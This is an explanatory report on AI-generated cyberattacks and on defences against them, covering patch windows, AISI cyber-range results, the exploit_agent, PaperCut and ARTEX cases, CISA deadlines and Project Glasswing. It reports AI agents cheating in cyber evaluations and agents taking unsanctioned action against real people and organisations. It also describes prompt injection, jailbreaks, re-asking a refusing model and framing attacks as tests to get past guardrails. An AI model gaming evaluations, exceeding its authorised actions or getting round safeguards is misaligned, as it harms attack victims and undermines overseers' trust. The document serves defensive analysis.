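# Defending AI systems and software against attacks generated by AI

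## What AI-generated attacks are and where defenders can act

An AI-generated attack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model produces some or all of the working parts: a malicious program, the code that breaks into a machine, the steps of a whole intrusion, or text that misleads another AI system. A small number of skilled people used to make all of these by hand. Defenders use ordinary software security (finding and fixing flaws, monitoring networks) and newer measures that apply to the AI models themselves. They can also use AI models to do this work.

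### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a software vulnerability as a flaw in a program's design or implementation that someone can use to compromise the program's security or operation. Most of the other terms describe what happens to such a flaw over time, and an invented example shows them most clearly.

Larkspur is a small open-source library that reads calendar invitations, and thousands of mail programs include it. It reserves memory for a 256-character event title but never checks whether the title is longer. An invitation with a very long title overwrites the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built invitation makes the mail program run the sender's commands. The missing check is called a vulnerability, and the invitation built to use it is called an exploit.

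In March a security researcher finds the missing check with the help of an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read the code, try an input, look at the crash and try again. She writes privately to the volunteer who maintains Larkspur and promises to publish nothing for ninety days, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maintainer starts with triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new and how bad it is. Once he confirms it, the flaw gets a CVE number, which is its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage follows. This one scores close to 10 because anybody who can send an email can reach it.

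He publishes the fix in May. If a criminal had found and exploited the same missing check in April, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. From May on it is an n-day, a vulnerability that has a fix, but the fix protects only the machines that have installed it. A hospital installs the new version in late June, so its patch window is about six weeks. Part of that time passes while the maker of the hospital's mail program adds the new Larkspur to its own product. During those weeks the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

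### Four kinds of generated attack

Malware is malicious code that can harm any machine an attacker gets it to run on, for example by encrypting files for ransom or copying passwords. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running and has it write code to get past antivirus software. The design is fragile because the service can suspend the attacker's account, and as of February 2026 capable models were still too large to pack inside the malware instead.

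An exploit threatens any software that contains the flaw, wherever it runs. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects attackers to mostly target open-source code, including the open-source parts of commercial products, because vulnerabilities are easier to find in code that anyone can read. Some exploits are much harder to write than others. According to CSET, an exploit for a simple web application often takes a few lines, while one for a memory flaw like Larkspur's may require controlling how the program lays out its data and bypassing protections that do not appear in the code.

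When a model carries out a whole intrusion, the target is an organisation's network. An agent gets a foothold, collects passwords and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the data or controls it was sent for. It may use exploits or rely only on careless settings. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions.

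The remaining kind of attack is an input aimed at another AI system. The usual example is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text into a web page or an email and the AI system that reads it follows the text as an instruction. Other examples are "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails forbid. Software can now search for jailbreaks without a person composing them.

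An AI system is therefore exposed in two ways. It runs on servers and libraries with vulnerabilities, which ordinary fixes can address. It also contains a model that takes in instructions and untrusted text through the same channel, a weakness that can't be fixed by adding a missing check. Suppose the hospital has an AI assistant that reads the calendar. The repaired Larkspur would accept an invitation of normal length whose title asks the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever solve this problem. It is more serious when the AI system is part of the defence, because an attacker who misleads the system may keep the organisation from noticing other attacks.

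### Five points of defence

Removing the flaw is the only permanent fix. This is mainly up to software makers, from large companies to unpaid maintainers, who can search their own code for flaws before release. Network owners can rarely remove flaws themselves. As Schneier notes, vendors control when their products are fixed, and buyers would need different licence terms to repair the software themselves.

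How long a flaw stays open depends on both the software's maker, who has to publish a fix, and the network's owner, who has to install it. Owners often start with the flaws rated most severe. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, thinks this habit is getting less safe because AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in. He is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells defensive products, but much of his advice costs little, such as agreeing in advance who may disconnect an affected system from the internet while engineers are still testing the permanent fix.

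The main protection against a zero-day is detecting intruders and limiting what they can reach, because the network owner can do both without anyone knowing the flaw. To detect intruders, the owner learns what normal traffic looks like and investigates anything else, such as a router that suddenly connects to an unfamiliar outside address. To limit their reach, the owner divides the network into segments and guards administrators' accounts, so that capturing one machine does not give the attacker access to the others.

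Model providers can restrict attackers' tools by training models to refuse, filtering requests and closing accounts. They can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does with Project Glasswing. But attackers can get around these restrictions once a comparable model is available for download. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. In a joint evaluation with AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting exploits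 or network attacks.

Governments and auditors act on these five points mostly through other people. Governments can test models before launch, make rules and publish advice. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections. Auditors check whether makers and owners do what they claim.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four subnets and a planted 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concluded in April only that Anthropic's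 model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

Zero Energy, the next range, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research zones, software on its machines that blocks suspicious activity, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. No one planted a route through it. The model begins without credentials and has to recover a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research zone. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according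 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 | AISI |
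| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Engadget |

The five hours in the headlines were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that that model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The article also lists several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' guardrails. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was there to respond to alarms. One of Windows' defences was off for technical reasons, the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards, and the network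 was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. This mistake probably matters most, because it makes the runs better evidence about getting from the edge of a network to its centre than about breaking in from outside.

AISI, however, regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tooling or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But he also says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team of defenders.

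A separate test gives his second remark some support. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a testing company that collaborated with OpenAI on the assessment, tested the model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class. It found zero-days in a widely used database and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, although the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would need a further flaw. On a smaller set of evasion exercises, the two models scored almost the same (52% and 51%), while success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. These results come from one company's exercises, but if evasion keeps improving more slowly than finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, detecting attacks will stay useful for longer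 than keeping flaws secret.

The speed of improvement is harder to measure. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. AISI then found two newer models well above even the faster trend, but it can no longer measure how far above, because its test suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more and those models solved nearly all of them. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another weakness in the scores.

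### Effects outside the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues see strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. They consider it uncertain whether this has made attacks more frequent or more damaging. Attack counts have risen, but better detection would also raise them, and it is seldom clear from incident reports what would have happened without AI. They judge that AI's contribution to the trend in data theft and ransomware is limited and probably secondary to other causes. They write that AI has so far mainly increased the speed or scale of familiar kinds of attack.

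Their February 2026 review stated that nobody had reported AI systems conducting a real-world attack from end to end. Later reports have weakened that claim. Later that year, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department as recent targets of "AI-assisted" attacks. Such accounts don't make clear how much the AI contributed to each attack, so cause and effect is about as uncertain as it was in February.

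### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The argument that defenders have an advantage starts with timing. A software maker can use a model to look for flaws in its code before releasing it, and it has the source code, which attackers on commercial products usually lack. Schneier points out that fixing a flaw permanently denies it to every attacker. Defenders can also share their findings and split the cost. A joint piece by the NCSC and AISI, introduced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, refers to *retaining* a defender advantage, which assumes that defenders already have one.

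The argument that attackers have the advantage begins with the fact that an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them. CSET cites Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, to show that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary programs. An exploit is still useful if it fails on one machine in five, but a fix that breaks one machine in five is a disaster, so makers and owners test fixes before installing them, and the flaw stays open while they do. A fix must also address the root cause. If Larkspur's maintainer checks only event titles, and event locations go through the same copying routine, he has stopped the researcher's invitation but left the vulnerability in place.

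How much protection repairs provide depends on how many flaws a program has, which nobody knows. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its maker repairs 15. If an attacker independently finds one of the original 20, there is a 75% chance that it has been repaired. If the program has 2,000 flaws and the maker repairs 15, the chance is under 1%. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and attackers and defenders with similar models will tend to find the same ones, which helps whoever searches first. Still, the number of repairs is a poor measure of a program's security without some estimate of how many flaws remain.

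The other crux is how quickly fixes reach the systems that need them. Schneier is less confident that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, and a lot of older software, especially in industrial equipment and household devices, has no one to update it or cannot be updated. Schneier thinks defenders have the advantage with new software and leaves the question open for the rest. deSouza similarly expects code to eventually become harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous period in which attackers search existing code for flaws. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, suggests that comparable tools on both sides would largely cancel out, and the advantage would then come from whatever people still do better than AI, such as recruiting insiders or attacking physical equipment.

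These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "defenders" includes both a browser maker that has its own security staff and a clinic whose scanner nobody has updated in ten years. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC says there will almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

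## Attacks built from published security fixes

Systems that fall behind on updates are exposed mainly to flaws that already have a fix. On 16 November 2026, according to Mynavi News, Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported a system that exploits such flaws, which Google calls exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, works out what the fix repaired, then writes and launches an exploit, without human approval at any step.

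### Why a fix reveals the flaw

In the Larkspur example, comparing the old and new code shows one extra line, which rejects event titles longer than 256 characters. An attacker who reads that line knows that the old version had no such check and can try a long title. To find the flaw from scratch, the attacker would have to read the whole library without knowing whether it contained one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google says attackers get more out of AI on n-days than on zero-days because the model has much less to read, mainly the two versions and the maker's notes.

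Comparing software before and after a fix is harder when the software is commercial, because customers get only the compiled program. An attacker has to reconstruct something like the source code from it, which used to take specialists weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, now Google's incident-response unit, in which attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

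Anthropic has measured how much its own models shorten the time between a fix's publication and a working exploit. Its researchers gave the models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned eight of these into exploits that ran the attacker's code, the first within an hour of the fix becoming public. The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without giving it the source code. It crashed the machine with 18 of them within six hours and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each. Models that were already publicly available did worse, though Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits.

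Anthropic sells these models and ran the tests itself. The Windows exploits also assume an attacker who already has an account on the machine, and The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026) acknowledges that to turn an exploit into an intrusion, an attacker must still find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the speed doesn't seem to be limited to Anthropic's own tests. In May, a security team using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a working attack on the website software Drupal 51 minutes after the fix came out. One member of the team writes in SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* that the model got stuck once and needed a person's help. He thinks an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

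### What Google saw and what it did not establish

Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data, which its operator had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the framework was connected to several commercial models and to others that ran locally. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells (hidden files that let an intruder control a web server) and removing webshells left by other attackers. A configuration file had comments in Russian, one of which labeled the access keys for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Records on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

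This is good evidence that somebody built the whole chain and kept it next to stolen data, but weaker evidence that the chain was used to steal the data. NDTV points out that Google has not explicitly tied the theft to any exploit the framework generated, named the operator or the victims, or said how many victims there were. The other scripts suggest that the operator may instead have guessed passwords or got into sites that rivals had already broken into. The word "pilot" also suggests a trial.

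Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in" in the same article. Costello's wording fits the published evidence better. Vanderlee may well have seen more than Google released, but outsiders can't check this.

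Only two months earlier, Google's analysts had written that they had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The change from September to November is real but smaller than it sounds, because the September report already described attackers using AI to turn disclosures into n-day exploits, and a separate case in which agents scanned for weaknesses and collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. The November report added one server on which the exploit went from draft to launch without human intervention. NDTV notes that Google also used the announcement to promote its own defensive products, although Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, did not claim that the methods were new. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount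 cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed issues, but much faster and at much greater scale.

### PaperCut and PHP

The victims of the August 2026 PaperCut attacks are better documented. PaperCut makes software that offices use to manage printers. One flaw in the software let an outsider skip the login and another let them load code, so the two together gave control of the server without a password. Researchers using AI had working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Within four days, an attacker was attacking organisations in bulk.

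The security company GreyNoise, whose findings NDTV summarises, counted at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker ran hundreds of AI agents, using OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and took passwords or similar credentials from 280 victims. According to GreyNoise, the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. If that is right, building the attack took very little of the four days, and an attacker who started on the first day could have finished that same day. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too quickly for a person to read an alarm.

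In the PHP case, much of the burden came from exploits that didn't work. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of websites, and AI had helped to find two flaws in it. A video of an attack and an early copy of the repaired code were public before the official fix came out on 21 October, so attackers could start comparing versions before owners had anything to install. After the fix, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits, most likely written with AI, that failed when tested. Security teams had to test them because one might have worked. Ruling out a plausible fake that a model can generate in minutes takes a person, a test machine and some care.

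### ARTEX and the rest of the intrusion

On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to carry out intrusions. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their own systems. The tool contains no model of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that most of the attackers' copies the FBI examined used cheap DeepSeek models, which showed no visible guardrails when the operator described the work as a test. Google's analysts have also seen attackers use similar frameworks named CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

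In some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI considers the tool especially effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. The owners of these systems are also likely to be the last to install fixes.

Attackers attempted sign-ins against more than 2,250 customers of a ConnectWise backup service, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, though these attempts are often reported as successful access. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers that the attackers compromised, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got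 into at least nine. Attackers can tolerate these low success rates because each attempt takes so few resources. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition still circulate.

These frameworks generate heavy, recognisable traffic and leave traces in their code, which makes them easier for defenders to notice than a careful human intruder. Google expects later versions to be harder to notice.

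### How much the zero-day counts show

Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026. The monthly average was 8 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, slightly above the 2025 figure, and August accounts for most of the increase.

Better detection could easily explain the smaller rise, because a zero-day is counted only if somebody notices the attack. If analysts noticed half of all zero-days in 2025, noticing 69% of the same number of attacks would lift the monthly count from 8 to 11, and defenders now have AI tools that help them search their records. A rise from 8 to 22 is much harder to explain this way. If analysts noticed more than 36% of zero-days in 2025, even perfect detection of the same number of attacks would give a count below 22. Nobody knows the true share, because there is no record of how many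 attacks everyone missed.

The timing is a better argument, because detection would have had to more than double between July and August to account for the jump, which seems unlikely. August was therefore probably a really bad month, but a single month's count can also reflect one or two groups using several flaws at once. Either way, the count is little evidence of AI's role, because it doesn't separate the zero-days that attackers found with a model from those they found without one.

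### The patch window in numbers

A simple model can estimate how many servers would still be unpatched after four days, the interval in the PaperCut case. If 10,000 servers have the same flaw and their owners patch half of the remaining ones every 7 days, the number still unpatched after *t* days is 10,000 × 0.5^(t/7). That is about 6,730 on day 4 and 513 on day 30. With a half-life of 2 days instead of 7, 2,500 servers would be unpatched on day 4 and practically none on day 30.

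| Days after the fix | Open, half-life 2 days | Open, half-life 7 days | Open, half-life 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,071 | 9,057 | 9,439 |
| 3 | 3,536 | 7,430 | 8,409 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 6,730 | 7,937 |
| 14 | 78 | 2,500 | 4,454 |
| 30 | 0 | 513 | 1,768 |

Under the weekly patching rhythm, an attacker who needed a month to build an attack from a published fix found 513 targets. One who needs four days finds 13 times as many, even though owners patch at the same speed. The faster patching rhythm removes nearly two thirds of the targets on day 4, but only about a fifth on day 1 and around 1% after 51 minutes, the time the Drupal team needed.

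Even the 7-day half-life is faster than the best-performing organisations achieved in Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, as cited by The Hacker News. Those organisations closed 30 to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly 9 to 14 days and is the reason for the last column. Across all organisations, the median time to a complete fix was 43 days, but only 26% of these flaws were completely fixed, so the median presumably leaves out the rest. The model also assumes that every machine is eventually fixed, whereas some real machines never will be. If 1,000 of the 10,000 machines are never fixed, at least 1,000 stay vulnerable whatever the half-life.

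### What official deadlines now require

In the United States, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), sets the deadlines for federal civilian agencies. On 10 June it replaced its earlier rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases each deadline on four factors: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives partial or total control.

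New rules from CISA in the United States give agencies 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to patch a flaw, according to 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, in the Taiwanese outlet iThome. The deadline is 3 days, including weekends, for a flaw that attackers already use on exposed systems if they can automate the exploit or if it gives them total control. Under the old rules, most flaws in CISA's catalogue had 14 to 21 days. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. India's national response team, CERT-In, advises a shorter deadline of 12 hours, "where feasible", for flaws under active attack on internet-facing systems.

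Under the old rules, an agency with the 10,000 servers could have left all of them unpatched on day 4 and still complied, but the new rule would require it to patch them all by the end of day 3. Slightly speeding up its weekly routine wouldn't be enough. To patch even 99% of the servers by then, it would have to fix half of the remaining ones about every 11 hours, so it has to prepare the emergency change before it knows which flaw will require it.

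CISA's Chris Butera said in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it believed agencies could meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet even the three-day deadline. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, written for companies that may face similar terms in government contracts, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic".

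It also identifies two gaps in the guidance, which does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA has listed them or flaws that have no fix. The first gap is the bigger problem for attacks as fast as the PaperCut one, because CISA can list a flaw as exploited only after somebody has exploited it. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must therefore also check whether an intruder got in before the fix, since installing it does not remove anyone already inside.

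### Ways to shorten or cover the window

Automatic updates do the most for the least effort, at least on phones, laptops and browsers, because the device installs the fix without waiting for its owner to remember. Anthropic chose Firefox for its test partly because the browser updates itself and Mozilla had moved from monthly to weekly minor releases, which makes it close to the best case for defenders. With automatic updates, however, owners give up the chance to test a fix before it is installed. Automatic updates also don't help when no fix is available. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October cyberattack were older models that no longer received fixes.

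If an owner has to test a fix before installing it, a temporary blocking rule can protect the system in the meantime. A filter in front of the web server inspects each request and drops those that look like the attack. For Larkspur, a mail filter could reject any invitation with a title over 256 characters within minutes of the announcement. The rule leaves the flaw in place, though, so an attacker who finds another route to it can still exploit it. A rule that is too broad also blocks legitimate users. The SC Media commentary therefore recommends testing the rule against the known exploit and its variants, and recording the system as "unpatched and mitigated" so that nobody mistakes the rule for a fix.

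Taking the service off the internet is more drastic but often more reliable, because the attacker then needs another way into the network before trying the flaw. CISA accepts it as a way to meet the three-day deadline. The disruption depends on who uses the service. An office can probably do without remote access to its print server for a week, but a hospital can't take its appointment system offline for that long. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* lists similar advice from the FBI on ARTEX, which is to inventory everything that faces the internet, including minor systems, and to allow access to cloud administration only from trusted networks. The inventory is tedious, but without it an owner may forget a system, such as a supplier portal, and leave it connected.

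Separating networks limits the damage when these measures fail. It is also why CISA set its strictest deadlines for the edge of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that intruders who are already inside mostly rely on valid passwords and careless settings, so faster fixing does less there than separation and stronger logins. The owner has to work out in advance which machines need to talk to each other, then keep those rules current as the network changes. This work can't wait until an attack is detected, because an attacker can move quickly. At one PaperCut victim, the attacker took over the most powerful account on the network within minutes of getting in.

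Software makers can also give attackers less time by publishing a fix and announcing it together. Open-source projects often fail to do this because they work in public. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the first exploit was ready 18 days before the release that contained the fix. The gap was much longer for Brotli, a Google compression library that many other programs include. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Brotli's developers put a fix for a serious flaw into the public code on 27 February 2026, with no new release and no warning. Anyone could read the fix for almost eight months before Node.js, which runs a great many web services, announced the flaw on 21 October. By the following Monday, a monitoring company had recorded attacks.

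The known attacks on Brotli came only after the announcement, which could be an argument for quiet fixes. That argument is weaker now that a model can continuously read every change to every popular library, which used to be too much work for anyone. The Drupal team was watching for such changes.

Joint release also has drawbacks. The developers must prepare the fix in private, with fewer people to test it, and coordinate with the makers of other products that include the library. Each additional person who knows makes a leak like the one before the PHP fix more likely. Telling users the date in advance helps them have staff ready, but it also helps attackers. The Drupal team used the advance notice to prepare its research before the fix appeared.

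### The case against patching fast

The usual objection to rushing fixes is that it leaves less time to test whether they will take a system down. The new federal rules partly address this by reducing the number of fixes that agencies have to rush. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The choice of that 1% could still be wrong. Microsoft had rated one of the Windows flaws that Mythos Preview exploited "Exploitation Unlikely", based on what human attackers find practical.

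Owners can also install an urgent fix in stages. Suppose an update crashes one server in 50. Installing it on all 10,000 at once would crash about 200. If the owner starts with 100 and watches them for an hour, there is an 87% chance that at least one crashes, alerting the owner to the problem. An hour's delay is short compared with the four days in the PaperCut case, but longer than the 51 minutes in the Drupal case.

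A poisoned update is a harder problem because it may appear to work normally for that hour. In 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into legitimate software packages, including security tools, and stole passwords and access keys from the organisations that installed them. HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools* describes the FBI's alert on the group. Automatic installation spreads malicious code as efficiently as it spreads fixes, and it reaches the owners who update first before anyone else.

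Waiting a few days to install an update gives other people time to discover any malicious code in it. This is a sensible precaution for routine new versions, since attackers aren't rushing to exploit the old ones. It is a bad policy for an exposed server with a flaw that attackers already exploit, because they can break in during those few days. The server's owner can block the attack or disconnect the service while checking the update's signature to confirm that it came from the maker, but this check won't catch malicious code if criminals have broken into the maker's release system.

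## Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

Attackers can't study a fix until its maker publishes it, so before then the advantage goes to whoever finds the flaw first. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders that advantage through Project Glasswing. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything comparable.

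### Who got access, and when

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could run it on their own code and open-source code, and use it to stage test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, with paid access afterwards, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

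To show what the model could do, Anthropic described flaws that earlier reviews had missed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it did not yet have safeguards that would block attackers without hindering defenders.

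On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

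Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be temporary. Over the summer it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone but refused cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing group. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both, and it had to disable Fable 5 worldwide, as eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports.

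Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August. That day, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could use the model to scan their own code through its Claude Security product. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader program for vetted security workers.

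### From scan to publication

Anthropic itself also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. If the model had scanned Larkspur, a candidate might have been a note that long event titles seem to crash the library.

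One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, in this case by sending an invitation with a very long title. If the crash is real, the firm rates its severity, as the model has already done and the maintainer may do later. Next, Anthropic or the firm checks whether a fix already exists and sends the maintainer a private report.

The maintainer writes and releases the fix. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner. Before the maintainer hears of the flaw, Anthropic's public ledger shows only the date of the entry and a hash of the report, a string of characters computed from the text that would change if a single letter did. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger also shows its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery, but not yet the project or the kind of flaw. Readers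 can later recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the report, though a match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, has these figures for the most serious open-source findings:

| Findings in open-source code, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
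| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and fixed | 75 |

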